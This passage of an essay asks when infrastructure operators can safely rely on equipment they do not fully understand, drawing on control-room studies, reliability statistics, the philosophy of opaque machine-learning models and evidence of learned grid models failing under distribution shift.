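When options run short and conditions stay volatile, operators work *just-for-now*. Roe gives the example of keeping a generator running when its maintenance is overdue. This may get the grid through the evening, but it makes a breakdown more likely the next day, when there may be even fewer alternatives. Operators want to leave this mode as soon as they can. At the worst points of the crisis, CAISO's reserves fell to about 1.5 percent. At a load of 30,000 megawatts, that is 450 megawatts, less than the output of one large power station.

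The last resort is to reduce the volatility directly, by giving orders that everyone has to follow *just-this-way*. CAISO ordered rolling blackouts, in which local utilities cut off one group of customers after another. De Bruijne and van Eeten count 27 hours of these over eight days. In total, the blackouts cut no more electricity than all the homes in the state use in an hour. Such orders depend on compliance, and some plants ignored CAISO's instructions during the crisis.

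A control room is in most danger when none of these modes is available. *A control room metric for evaluating success and failure in high reliability* says that a crisis begins for operators when they run out of options, whereas the public usually thinks it begins later, when the service stops. CAISO still keeps some options outside its automated market. Its 2025 training material describes one of them, "exceptional dispatch", in which an operator manually instructs a plant because the market's normal operation cannot deal with a threat to reliability.

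### Three kinds of uncertainty

Schulman's objection that engineers can break uncertainty down into questions rests on three categories, and operators do something different about each.

*Parameter uncertainty* is uncertainty about inputs, such as how accurate and precise a sensor is. Operators compare several sources, check the sensors often and work with a range instead of a single number. At Three Mile Island, a direct measurement of the relief valve's position would have shown that the indicator light was misleading.

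*Model uncertainty* is uncertainty about assumptions, including assumptions about what causes what. Engineers challenge these assumptions and use *sensitivity analysis*, which means changing an input or an assumption to see how much the result changes. Suppose a company has 1,100 megawatts available and forecasts demand of 1,000 megawatts, assuming a high of 30 degrees tomorrow. If the forecast rises to 1,150 megawatts at 33 degrees, a day three degrees hotter than expected could leave the company 50 megawatts short, so the operator will want more reserve. The staff at Three Mile Island made a false assumption about what a correct pressuriser reading meant, so a more accurate gauge would not have helped them.

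*Incompleteness uncertainty* is uncertainty about what nobody has thought of. Schulman reports that people in planning meetings at reliable organisations keep asking what they are leaving out. News from other plants can also help, as the warning from Davis-Besse would have helped. But operators cannot calculate whether they have thought of everything.

The best protection here is a fallback that works whatever the cause. A reserve of 1,000 megawatts can replace a lost plant whether a fire, a software fault or something new has stopped it. De Bruijne and van Eeten borrow a related argument from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who warned that resources spent defending against one predicted danger are not available for dangers nobody predicted. Even a general fallback has limits. Cutting off customers helps with almost any shortage of power, but not with high voltage, which was the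 problem in Spain.

### Service experience

Operators also trust a lot of equipment simply because it has worked for a long time. An engineer who has never studied the inside of a relay may know that thousands like it have run for decades. Downer, who thinks even well-founded engineering theories can be wrong, uses this kind of evidence to explain why airliners are so safe.

Aviation regulators require catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as less than about one in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer can confirm a rate that low by testing. In *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) and *Rational Accidents* (2024), Downer argues that calculations cannot confirm it either, because they rely on the same fallible theories as the tests. In his view, the industry knows its aircraft are reliable because airlines have flown large numbers of very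 similar ones for a long time, and because investigators studied the crashes and manufacturers corrected the designs. Manufacturers also change their designs slowly, so most of what they have learned still applies to the next model. They used carbon-fibre composites in smaller parts for decades before Boeing built the fuselage of a large airliner, the 787, from them.

This explains how people can be right to trust a machine they don't fully understand. The Aloha accident showed that engineers had been wrong about how cracks spread, and airlines then changed how they inspected and repaired older aircraft. But this kind of learning depends on accidents that can kill people. Downer contrasts airliners with nuclear reactors, which are few and varied, and whose accidents can do too much harm for anyone to plan on learning from them.

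A track record is also specific to a design. The 737 had been in service for nearly 50 years when Boeing introduced a new version, the 737 MAX, with software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. The millions of flights by earlier versions provided good evidence about the parts Boeing had kept but none about the new software.

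### What a clean record can prove

If a safety device has the same probability *p* of failing each time it has to work, and the trials are independent, the probability that it works *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which *n* straight successes would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring, so engineers find it by solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. After 300 successes and no failures, an engineer can say with 95 percent confidence that the device fails less than about once in 100 demands.

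The same reasoning works for equipment that runs continuously. Showing that its failure rate is below one per 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 hours without a failure, or 3.4 years on one installation. If it fails once during the trial, the requirement rises to about 47,000 hours. A company with 100 identical installations could collect 30,000 hours in less than two weeks. But the calculation assumes that conditions during the trial are like those in later use, and a two-week trial in May would not show how the equipment performs in winter storms.

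A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per hour is not very good. A company with 2,000 components that each failed this often, whether AI or relays, could expect a failure about every five hours.

For the aviation standard of one failure in a billion hours, the same calculation gives three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years on one installation. Two papers applied this reasoning to software in 1993. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that nobody could test for such low failure rates in a practical amount of time. They also rejected the popular workaround of having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. This method relies on the versions failing independently, so that several moderately reliable programs make one extremely reliable system,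 but experiments had found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Showing that the versions were independent enough would take about as much testing as the developers had hoped to avoid.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. By their calculation, someone who knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing can give it no more than about an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. They found that adding other evidence, such as a careful development process or the record of similar programs, would still not be enough to establish ultrahigh reliability. A program might be that reliable, but its developers could not show it in advance.

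A fallback makes reliability much easier to demonstrate. Suppose that a learned model running a water company's pumps gives a dangerous command less than once in 10,000 hours, and that the simple pressure controller backing it up fails less than once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If these failures are independent, the pipes are in danger less than once in 10 million hours. Demonstrating this by running the complete system would take 30 million hours, or more than 3,400 years. The company could instead support the two figures with 30,000 hours of running the model and 3,000 tests of the pressure controller. It would still have to use the design to argue that the failures are independent, for instance by showing that the two controllers use different sensors.

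People often claim far more reliability than their records support. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a shuttle. By the rule above, that record was consistent with a failure rate as high as about 1 in 8. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that some managers had put the risk at 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

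### Did the researchers only study successes?

NASA is also a problem for the control-room research. It had many of the features that researchers associate with high reliability, such as technical competence and elaborate procedures, and Boin and van Eeten use it to show that these do not guarantee safety. Schulman could answer that high reliability organisations run mature technology, and that the shuttle was never mature. That is a fair point, but the theory becomes hard to test if researchers are too quick to exclude organisations that fail.

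Critics have long complained that the field studied organisations that were already doing well. The Berkeley group started in the 1980s with aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, and asked why they had not failed. Karlene Roberts, one of the group's founders, concedes much of the criticism in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. She admits that most researchers still begin by choosing organisations they think are reliable, and then have trouble telling which habits matter because organisations that failed may have had the same ones. She retells an old story, probably untrue, about an officer who watched a gun crew train on the eve of the Second World War. One man stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched, and nobody knew why until a veteran of the previous war explained that he was holding the horses. Roberts suspects that reliable organisations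 also have habits that no longer serve a purpose.

It is also hard to measure what these organisations are good at. Boin and van Eeten note that people tend to infer resilience from survival, which makes it circular to explain survival by resilience. CAISO's operators often credited luck when they avoided failure, and one shift manager said he had caught a problem only because he happened to be changing the voltage at the time. De Bruijne and van Eeten found that reliability norms also gradually changed to fit the new conditions. Outages in California stayed within the usual range during the crisis, but other indicators, including overloaded lines, showed that the grid was running closer to failure. De Bruijne observes in *Networked reliability* that researchers never agreed on one list of the conditions that make an organisation reliable.

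These ideas have also been hard to transfer to settings where failure is harder to identify. *High-Reliability Health Care* offers hospitals five principles from the work of Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, including a preoccupation with failure and a reluctance to simplify. But a patient can die after excellent treatment, so a hospital cannot treat every death as an error in the way a grid company can treat a collapse. Schulman himself doubts that "reliability" has a clear meaning for a mental hospital's work with individual patients.

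Researchers who study high-reliability organisations have replied to the charge that they select successes. In 1993 Gene Rochlin of Berkeley proposed six criteria for identifying such organisations, which mostly concern the demands on them. For example, an organisation must stay reliable to be allowed to operate, and it cannot easily give up safety for output. An organisation can meet criteria like these and still have an accident. Roe and Schulman add in *A control room metric for evaluating success and failure in high reliability* that control rooms provide many small failures to study, because conditions often leave the permitted range without causing a disaster. Researchers have analysed such cases statistically.

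This helps with the shortage of failures, but less with the problem of transfer, because much of the evidence still comes from a few control rooms. Newer work has tried to make the interviews more systematic. *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations* (Kutsch, Siala and colleagues, 2025) uses the repertory grid, a structured interview method, to study how members of a large defence organisation decide whether an incident was a near miss or an accident. The method makes people's judgements easier to compare, though it does not show which judgements make the organisation safer. The research as a whole is convincing evidence that skilled people can run hazardous systems with incomplete knowledge, but much weaker evidence about which of their practices make this possible.

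### When ignorance is tolerable

The control-room studies and the statistics point to five conditions under which an infrastructure company can reasonably use equipment it does not fully understand. A company does not always need all five equally. Early warning, for example, matters less if a relief valve physically limits the damage. The conditions are the same regardless of why the knowledge is missing, so a new kind of ignorance would be dangerous mainly if it made one of them harder to meet.

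The equipment's behaviour has to be *bounded*, meaning that somebody must know the worst it can do, even if nobody can predict what it will do next. A water company can tolerate a pump controller that behaves in puzzling ways if the pump cannot produce enough pressure to burst the pipes.

Operators need visible warning signs on an instrument that somebody watches and can interpret. The inverters that disconnected during the Blue Cut fire gave no such sign beforehand.

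Operators or automatic devices need time to react. The final cascade in Spain and Portugal took about half a minute, too little time for anyone in a control room to work out what was happening. Schulman suggests letting automation act where people would be too slow to bring the system to safety, and slowing other actions enough for operators to use their judgement. He expects automation to help most where there are few control variables, conditions vary little and feedback is fast.

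The company needs a fallback that does not depend on the same equipment and is unlikely to fail for the same reason. Manual control counts as a fallback only if staff still practise it.

Finally, the *design has to stay the same* for long enough to build a useful record. Strictly speaking, any change restarts that record unless engineers can show that it does not affect the behaviour they care about. This is often easy for a relay, since a new casing, for example, does not alter the current at which it trips. It is much harder when a supplier sends an updated AI model.

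## Is the opacity of a learned model a different kind of ignorance?

Long before language models, philosophers of science were arguing about something close to Wardley's claim that nobody can explain a learned model. Computers had already given scientists results that no person could check step by step.

### What no human could know

Much of the debate starts from a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a certain time if she does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", the things about the process that bear on whether she should believe the result. It is *essentially* opaque to her if, given her nature, she could never know them all. An operator who has not read the manual for a relay can end her ignorance by reading it, but no amount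 of study would remove essential opacity.

Humphreys had conventional simulations in mind. A simulation of a power grid solves equations that engineers know well, but it takes billions of small arithmetic steps, too many for even a large team to check. Hochstein's telephone network is different because its specialists may together know what none of them knows alone. Humphreys dated the change to the 1940s, when scientists first ran simulations on electronic computers. Power companies began calculating grid flows by computer in the 1950s, so by his standard essential opacity reached infrastructure about 70 years ago.

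The standard may be too strict, though. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that nobody needs to check the individual sums in a simulation. People chose the equations, and mathematicians have worked out when the methods for solving them are reliable. A person could in principle do the whole calculation by hand. CAISO's market monitors, for example, explained the $159 price using RTMA's rules and the power plants' limits, without retracing all of the program's arithmetic. If the unknown steps in a simulation are mostly irrelevant, the question is whether the unknown parts of a learned model are too.

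Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, think that nearly all models trained on large datasets are opaque both in practice and in principle. They are opaque in practice because they have too many parameters for anyone to examine, and because developers may replace a model before reviewers have finished with it. But Wood and Rebera also call a system opaque in principle when researchers have not yet worked out the mathematics behind it, which is a weaker condition than essential opacity because somebody may still do so. Nobody has shown that learned models must remain opaque, but infrastructure companies are installing them now.

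### A relay and a fault classifier

The arguments are easier to compare using two devices that do the same job. A large transformer, which changes electricity from one voltage to another, can burn out if a fault develops in its windings. A protective relay therefore compares the current going in with the current coming out, which should roughly match after the relay adjusts for the change in voltage. If they don't, the relay disconnects the transformer within a few hundredths of a second.

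This would cause trouble whenever operators switched a transformer on, because the iron core briefly draws a large current that does not come out the other side. Engineers solved the problem by looking at the shape of this *inrush* current. It is lopsided and usually contains a strong *second harmonic*, a component that alternates at twice the grid's normal frequency. A typical relay will not trip if the second harmonic is more than about 15 percent of the main component.

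Suppose the relay nevertheless disconnects a healthy transformer as operators switch it on. The company's protection engineer downloads the recording and, within an hour or so, finds the explanation, a second harmonic of only 11 percent. She may need a few days and a call to the manufacturer to learn that transformers with newer core steel can produce less of this harmonic. She cannot predict the next inrush exactly, because it depends partly on the moment the breaker closes, but she knows how the relay will respond to any given inrush. She can lower the limit to 10 percent and work out which real faults the relay might then be slow to clear.

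Now suppose the company uses a learned fault classifier instead. Its developers trained a neural network, a model made of many layers of simple calculations, on 50,000 recordings and simulations of transformer currents, each labelled "fault" or "no fault". Nobody wrote a rule about the second harmonic. The classifier may well make fewer mistakes than the relay, but it too disconnects a healthy transformer.

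The engineer can feed in the same recording and get the same output. She can also alter the recording and see whether the error persists. Perhaps it does when she raises the second harmonic to 14 percent, but not when she shifts the moment the breaker closes by a millisecond. After some weeks, she and the supplier might conclude that the classifier tends to fail on newer steel when the breaker closes at a certain point in the cycle. This description would be useful, but it would be based only on the recordings they had tried, and they could not derive from it what the classifier would do with a current of some other unusual shape.

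So both errors can be partly explained, though the classifier's takes longer to explain. The explanations differ more in how much they help with the next error.

### Why access is not explanation

The engineer can have the classifier's complete file of parameters, and the computer does exactly what those parameters specify. Duede accepts that learned models are fully transparent in this mathematical sense, but points out that nobody can, in general, interpret the parameters in terms of the thing the model is about, or say how they work together to produce an output.

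A very small example shows what an interpretation adds. Two sensors each report 1 for a fault and 0 for no fault, and a company wants an alarm when they disagree. Either of these formulas will do, where max(*x*, 0) means *x* if it is positive and 0 otherwise:

- max(*a* + *b*, 0) − 2 × max(*a* + *b* − 1, 0)
- max(*a* − *b*, 0) + max(*b* − *a*, 0)

Both formulas give 1 when exactly one sensor reports a fault and 0 when the sensors agree, so testing all four combinations cannot distinguish them. But if damaged wiring makes both sensors read 0.5, the upper formula gives 1 and raises a false alarm, while the lower one gives 0. An engineer can predict this error, which no test had revealed, by reading the formulas, since the upper one depends only on the total of the two readings and the lower one depends on their difference.

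Neural networks consist largely of pieces like these, but a classifier might have a million parameters. At one multiplication a second, the engineer could do a million in under 12 days. She would get the number the computer had given her at the start, and would be no better able to predict the next error. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a mountain of tape, and nobody could find the turbulence in it without already having the concept.

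The relay also does a lot of arithmetic that nobody reads, but its steps produce named quantities, such as the second harmonic, and a person chose each limit for a reason. Duede found no good evidence that the parameters of large networks amount to general rules that people could understand. He was writing about the methods of 2022, so better research could narrow this gap.

### What the model learned

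The philosopher Florian Boge thinks that two things are hidden in a neural network. One is how it works, including how training adjusts the parameters. He regards this as a continuation of the opacity of simulations, and not necessarily a serious obstacle to understanding the world. The other is what the model learned, meaning the patterns in the data that it relies on. Boge argues that this has no counterpart in simulations. People who build a simulation write their ideas about its subject into the program, whereas the developers of a neural network start with data, and training may pick out a pattern they have never thought of.

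He supports the distinction with an experiment in which particle physicists found out what information their networks were using without examining the networks' parameters. They trained the networks to separate the traces of a hypothetical particle from background events, then removed information about the particle's mass from the data and checked how much worse the networks performed. For one version of the particle, the networks could no longer tell it from the background. For another, the networks still had some success until the physicists also removed information about the angles at which the particles flew off.

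Protection engineers could try the same with the fault classifier by removing the second harmonic from every recording and measuring the drop in accuracy. If accuracy fell to chance, they would know that the classifier had learned more or less the same rule as the relay. If accuracy stayed high, the classifier must have been using something else, and they would have to think of other features to remove.

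The experiment worked because the physicists had generated the data themselves and knew which quantities might matter. Engineers know a good deal about transformer faults, so they are in a fairly similar position. Boge is most worried about networks that find patterns in fields where scientists have no theory to compare those patterns with. The infrastructure equivalent might be a model that monitors thousands of readings from across a grid and flags some combinations as unusual, when nobody has a list of candidate explanations to test. This kind of opacity therefore depends on the task as well as on the model.

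### Neither instrument nor expert

Engineers trust many things they cannot explain, and Duede asks whether any of the usual grounds for this trust also apply to learned models. He first considers instruments that work through a physical process. Astronomers in the seventeenth century did not know why their lenses magnified, and people tested for acids with litmus for centuries before the concept of pH existed. They could still rely on both because the natural processes involved stayed the same and their limits could be found by trial. Old electromechanical relays also work this way, since the current moves a part that opens the breaker. A modern digital relay is closer to Duede's second kind of instrument, which follows a procedure that people designed. Users can trust it because somebody knows the principles behind the procedure and the conditions under which they apply.

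The classifier fits neither description. Its output comes from a mathematical function rather than directly from a physical process, and nobody can state the principles behind that function.

A physicist may reasonably believe a theorem on a respected mathematician's word, without being able to follow the proof, but only if somebody has followed it. Duede quotes the philosopher John Hardwig, who wrote that "the chain of appeals to authority must end somewhere", and that it must end with a person who has the evidence. This closely resembles Wardley's argument about the chain of comprehension. Duede argues that even if a learned model had reasons for its outputs, nobody could examine them. If so, a company that trusted the classifier as it would trust an expert would be relying on a chain that ends with nobody who has the evidence.

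He thinks that scientists can be justified in trusting learned models, so he does not conclude that people should stop using them. But the justification must come from somewhere new, and he expects experiments on the models themselves to supply some of it. He doubts that a record of past successes is enough. Two models can do equally well on every test and then behave differently in use, as the two alarm formulas did. This problem is less serious for service experience with relays, because engineers also know why a relay works, which gives them grounds to expect it to keep working.

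The philosopher Juan Durán is more optimistic. In *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* (2023), he holds that people can be justified in believing an algorithm's output without seeing its inner workings, provided that they have good evidence that it is reliable. *Beyond transparency* (2025), a later statement of the theory, counts the developers' expertise as part of this evidence, including their choice of data and settings. A company could ask whether the fault classifier's developers knew enough about transformers to include ones with newer core steel in the training data. The answer could give the company a good reason to trust or reject the classifier, but would not by itself explain to the engineer why a particular trip had happened.

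Philosophers have had a similar argument about responsibility. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, starts from the view that scientists can properly trust only those who can take responsibility for their work, and thinks opaque AI creates a problem for this view. *Of opaque oracles* replies that depending on such models raises no new problem of this kind, and gives the counterexample of AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Laboratories can determine many of these shapes independently, so people can take responsibility for checking the predictions even if they cannot explain them.

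A biologist can usually check a predicted shape before anything important depends on it. A company can check the classifier too, by inspecting a transformer after a trip and finding nothing wrong, but by then the transformer has gone out of service. If the classifier missed a real fault, the engineer finds out after the transformer has caught fire.

### Answers without theory

Jonathan Zittrain, who studies law and technology, calls relying on answers that nobody can explain "intellectual debt". His 2022 chapter *Intellectual Debt* compares it to borrowing, because a society gets the benefit of an answer immediately and puts off finding the explanation. By his account, chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, but scientists did not explain how it works until 1995. The leaflet for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, still says that its mechanism is unknown.

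Zittrain worries that people cannot predict how an unexplained answer will hold up in unusual conditions, and that companies satisfied with answers will not pay anyone to look for theories. He also worries about systems that affect one another. In 2011 a biologist noticed an ordinary used book about flies listed on Amazon for more than $1.7 million. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the second seller's, and the second seller's software set its price at 1.27059 times the first's, so each round raised both prices by about 27 percent.

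The biologist worked this out in a few days with arithmetic, because each seller was following a simple rule. If two learned models on neighbouring parts of a grid drove each other's outputs up like this, engineers could see it happening but would find it harder to predict when it would happen again. The number of possible interactions also rises faster than the number of components. A company with 20 AI components has 190 pairs to consider, and one with 2,000 has almost 2 million.

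This is mainly an argument that risk will increase. Zittrain himself says that machine learning extends an old practice from drug discovery to many other fields. If people have lived with unexplained medicines for more than a century, unexplained answers are not a new kind of ignorance for society, even if they are new to the people who protect power transformers.

Alex London, a philosopher who works on medical ethics, uses the same history to defend opaque models. Doctors have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being sure why it works. They have also been badly misled by theories. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes much more tissue than other operations for breast cancer, because they believed it made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. London concludes that in fields with weak causal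 knowledge, careful testing matters more than explanation, and that a general preference for simpler but less accurate models would lead to more deaths. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretable models against the charge that preferring them is a "lethal prejudice". That charge is plausible only if the interpretable model is less accurate.

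London is right that a tested result can be sound even if the explanation for it is false. The Aloha accident illustrates the same point with theories of metal fatigue. But he contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where experts know most of the relevant causes. Transformer protection is much more like structural engineering, so a company that replaced the relay with the classifier would give up an explanation it already had.

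Testing is also harder for the company than for a drug manufacturer. If it has 200 transformers and each develops an internal fault once in 100 years, it will see about two faults a year. To show with 95 percent confidence that the classifier misses fewer than 1 in 100 faults, it would need about 300 faults without a miss, which would take 150 years. It could pool records with other companies, but most of the test cases would probably have to come from simulations. Engineers base those simulations on their theory of how transformers fail, so here the testing that London recommends depends on the kind of knowledge he wants it to replace.

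London discusses another example, a neural network that estimated the risk of dying from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. This matched the records, because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where they survived more often. If a hospital had used the score to decide who needed intensive care, it could have withheld that care from asthma patients, and some could have died. The network's predictions were accurate as long as nobody changed the treatment, and people needed causal knowledge to see the danger. A model trained on a power company's maintenance records could similarly rate its worst equipment as safe, because crews had been taking special care of it.

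### The standard for people

People cannot fully explain their own judgements either. As Ross (2022) reports in *AI and the expert*, John Zerilli and his co-authors argued in 2019 that many proposed rules would hold AI to a higher standard of transparency than people normally have to meet, and higher than necessary. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied that there may be a double standard but it is appropriate. Ross thinks both sides should instead have compared AI with specialists, whose reasoning is opaque to most of the people who sensibly rely on it.

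An experienced protection engineer might glance at a recording and say that it shows inrush, not a fault, though she may not know exactly how she can tell. CAISO's operators also used a great deal of tacit knowledge, and their employer trusted them without asking them to turn it all into rules. It would be odd to reject a model that gives advice merely because its output, like these people's judgments, cannot be fully explained.

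But the engineer can answer a colleague's questions, such as whether a weaker second harmonic would change her mind or what might fool her. Her answers may be partly wrong, since people often invent reasons for what they have done, but other engineers can check them against what they know about transformers. Ross's comparison has the same limit. A specialist's reasoning may be opaque to the public but clear to other specialists, whereas the classifier's developers cannot follow its reasoning any better than the company can.

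The comparison with people also suits some jobs better than others. Zerilli's argument is quite strong when a model advises an operator, because the alternative is often a human adviser. But no person could disconnect a transformer in a few hundredths of a second. The alternative to the classifier is the relay, so it is not a double standard to ask that the classifier be as easy to explain as the relay.

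### Opacity as a choice

In *The fallacy of inscrutability* (2018), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll rejects the idea that some computer systems are inscrutable by nature. He points out that somebody decided each system was fit for its purpose, and must have had reasons that others can ask for. People can understand a system's design by finding out what its developers wanted, which alternatives they considered and how they tested the result. They can also study its inputs, outputs and effects. Kroll thinks publishing the code is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. He says developers can make any system reproducible, and regards failing to do so when it matters as malpractice.

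If the company has kept the recording and the exact version of the fault classifier, the engineer can reproduce the false trip in minutes. If the supplier has kept proper design records, she may find that the training data contained no transformers with the newer steel. That would explain the error and give her good reason to expect more errors on the same kind of transformer. A company that cannot do these things has mostly itself or its supplier to blame, because some of what people call the mystery of AI is bad record-keeping.

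Kroll admits that learned models are generally hard to understand as mechanisms, but calls this barrier illusory because companies choose to use such models. A company can choose to keep the relay, or to buy a model small enough to understand. But if it chooses the classifier, some mystery remains, because that choice does not help anyone work out how the classifier will respond to a current unlike those in the tests. Kroll's argument is most convincing as an account of who is responsible for the ignorance.

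### Learning from failures

In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schliesser also looks at the organisations around the technology. He notes that rulers have never been able to watch everything done in their name. They created bureaucracies to help, found that these were opaque too, and added auditors, specialists and courts to keep them in check. He therefore thinks that large language models intensify an old governance problem rather than create a new kind.

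He makes a partial exception for learning from disasters. Investigators of an air crash work backwards from the wreckage and the flight recorder to the cause. If a language model contributed to a disaster, investigators could establish what its output was and what harm it did, but perhaps not why the model produced it. One commenter, D. S. Battistoli, thought this undermined the comparison with bureaucracies, because a ruler can send an auditor to find out why officials did something, but no auditor can do this for a language model. Another commenter, who works in operations research, said an expert can trace how the inputs to a conventional optimisation program led to its result, but has to rely on statistics about performance for a machine-learning model. He thought language models were even harder to account for, because their developers do not train them for the specific problems that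 users give them.

Schliesser says that nothing like a flight recorder exists for language models. For a fixed fault classifier, though, a company can have something better, because its engineers can rerun a mistake as often as they like and change one detail each time. Investigators can't repeat an aircraft crash under identical conditions. The engineers lose this advantage if the supplier runs the model on its own computers and replaces it without notice.

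After the Iberian blackout, the experts knew the physics but lacked some of the records. The engineer has almost the reverse problem, because she can have a perfect record of the classifier's error and still lack a theory that connects it to the next one. This kind of ignorance is new in transformer protection, although doctors would find it familiar. It is also narrower than Wardley's claim that nobody understands the model, since people can know how they trained it, what data they used and how it performed on every test.

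A learned model's opacity matters more when a company needs to predict individual outputs. A water company whose pumps cannot burst the pipes does not need a theory of the model that controls them. But if a classifier is the only protection on a transformer, the operator needs to know how it will respond to a fault that nobody has recorded or simulated, and at present nobody can predict that.

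## Which properties of learned models weaken the usual safeguards?

A company that cannot predict what a learned model will do next can still test it, monitor it in use, build up a service record and keep a backup ready. But each safeguard relies on the equipment behaving in a certain way, and learned models often behave differently. Much of the recent evidence comes from power grids, because researchers there can compare a model's results with those of a conventional calculation.

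### No complete specification

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, spent several years at an engineering firm where colleagues built equipment that had to work the first time, including a sensor for a spacecraft that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. He doesn't claim to be an expert in high-reliability engineering, but he says it seemed to depend on knowing exactly what the device should do in every situation the engineers cared about. For example, a specification might require one measurement every few milliseconds, with noise below a set limit, across a stated range of conditions. It also seemed to depend on understanding the device well enough to predict test results, so that when a result surprised the engineers, they knew they had overlooked something.

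Byrnes argues that nobody can write down what a future AI that founds and runs companies on its own should do on a given day. Infrastructure models have much narrower jobs, so his argument applies to them less strongly. A transformer's fault classifier, for example, should trip only for faults inside the transformer. That purpose is clear, but it doesn't give engineers a specific rule to test. By contrast, if a relay should hold back whenever the second harmonic is above 15 percent, a tester can apply currents with 14 and 16 percent and know what ought to happen. Gazos, Kahn and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Organising AI for safety* about proposed AI controllers for microgrids, small grids that can disconnect from the main one and run alone. The developers do not decide in advance what the controller should do with a particular input.

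Developers instead rely on a score, such as the average error on a set of test cases, and a good score can hide a serious fault. *ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 learning methods on *optimal power flow*, a task that does have a complete specification. The program looks for the cheapest combination of power plant outputs that meets demand without overloading a line or breaking any other limit. Conventional programs solve this well but can be slow on large grids, and a trained network can answer much faster. The comparison used standard test grids with 30, 118 and 300 buses, the points where lines, plants and customers connect.

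One of the methods was linear regression, which fits straight-line relationships. On the 300-bus grid, with simplified equations, its plans broke the network's limits, which allowed them to cost slightly less (within 0.003 percent) than the best plan that obeyed those limits. A developer who looked only at cost would have missed the problem, but the researchers found it because someone had written the limits down.

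Some readers replied to Byrnes that engineers don't need to specify everything a system should do, only what it must never do. This works fairly well for infrastructure, where companies already list events to prevent and can check commands against known limits. But such a list covers only the dangers somebody has thought of. Spain's automatic defences, for example, did not help against high voltage.

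Conventional software has incomplete specifications too. CAISO's dispatch program contained a false assumption about power plants, but the monitors could find it because the designers had written it as a rule. When a learned model gets something wrong, there may be no rule to find, and this is a difference in kind. The difference matters most in jobs that companies give to learned models because nobody can write the rules. It matters much less in optimal power flow, as long as the company checks each answer against the grid's limits before using it.

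### Accuracy can fall without warning

Distribution shift, a change that makes the inputs in use differ from the training data, can ruin a model's accuracy without making its outputs look strange. Suppose a town gets electricity from a cheap plant, over a line that can carry 100 megawatts, and also has an expensive plant of its own. A developer trains a model on days when the town used between 50 and 95 megawatts. The right plan on all of those days was to take everything from the cheap plant, so the model learns to do that. One cold evening, the town needs 120 megawatts. The right plan is to take 100 megawatts from the cheap plant and 20 from the expensive one, but the model assigns all 120 to the cheap plant and overloads the line by 20 percent.

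Large grids have hundreds of such limits, and more of them start to matter as demand rises. Liu and colleagues tested their methods under heavy load, with congested lines. An ordinary neural network, which ranked highest on the full equations, had an error of 0.306 percent on the 118-bus grid in conditions like those of its training, and 87.063 percent under heavy load. Some methods kept their plans mostly within the limits, largely because a conventional correction step ran after the network, which took extra computing time. For the town, that step could be a single line of code that caps the flow on the power line at 100 megawatts.

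Heavy load shows up in a model's inputs, but a line outage may not. If a storm takes out a line, customers may use exactly as much electricity as they did on a training day, while the power takes a different route. *Gradient-Free Topology Adaptation for Power Flow Surrogates via In-Context Whitening* (2026) reports that the errors of learned models grew by a factor of 10 to 100 after one or two outages. A monitor that compared demand with the training data would not have detected the change. A network that received the grid's new layout as an input lost about as much accuracy as those that did not.

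More data of the same sort would not solve this. *Revisiting data-driven dynamic security assessment with a tabular foundation model* (2026) discusses classifiers that predict whether a grid would stay stable after a certain fault. A fault in a new place moves the true boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, and the old data do not show where the new boundary lies. Developers need either examples of the new fault or causal assumptions about it. They can make the problem easier by giving the model a numerical description of each fault. A new fault may then lie between two familiar ones, so the model only has to interpolate.

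In *PFΔ* (2025), models trained only on the intact grid generally did badly after outages. Adding single outages to their training improved their results on both single and double outages. But none of them was as accurate as Newton-Raphson, the standard method for solving a grid's equations, which starts with a guess and repeatedly corrects it.

Ordinary equipment can also fail silently. In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil engineer distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare. In a refinery, a rarely used valve may be stuck open without anyone noticing until they urgently need to close it. Companies therefore test such valves regularly. Regular testing could miss the problem with a learned model, because nothing inside the model has broken and it could pass the same test every month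 while the grid around it changed.

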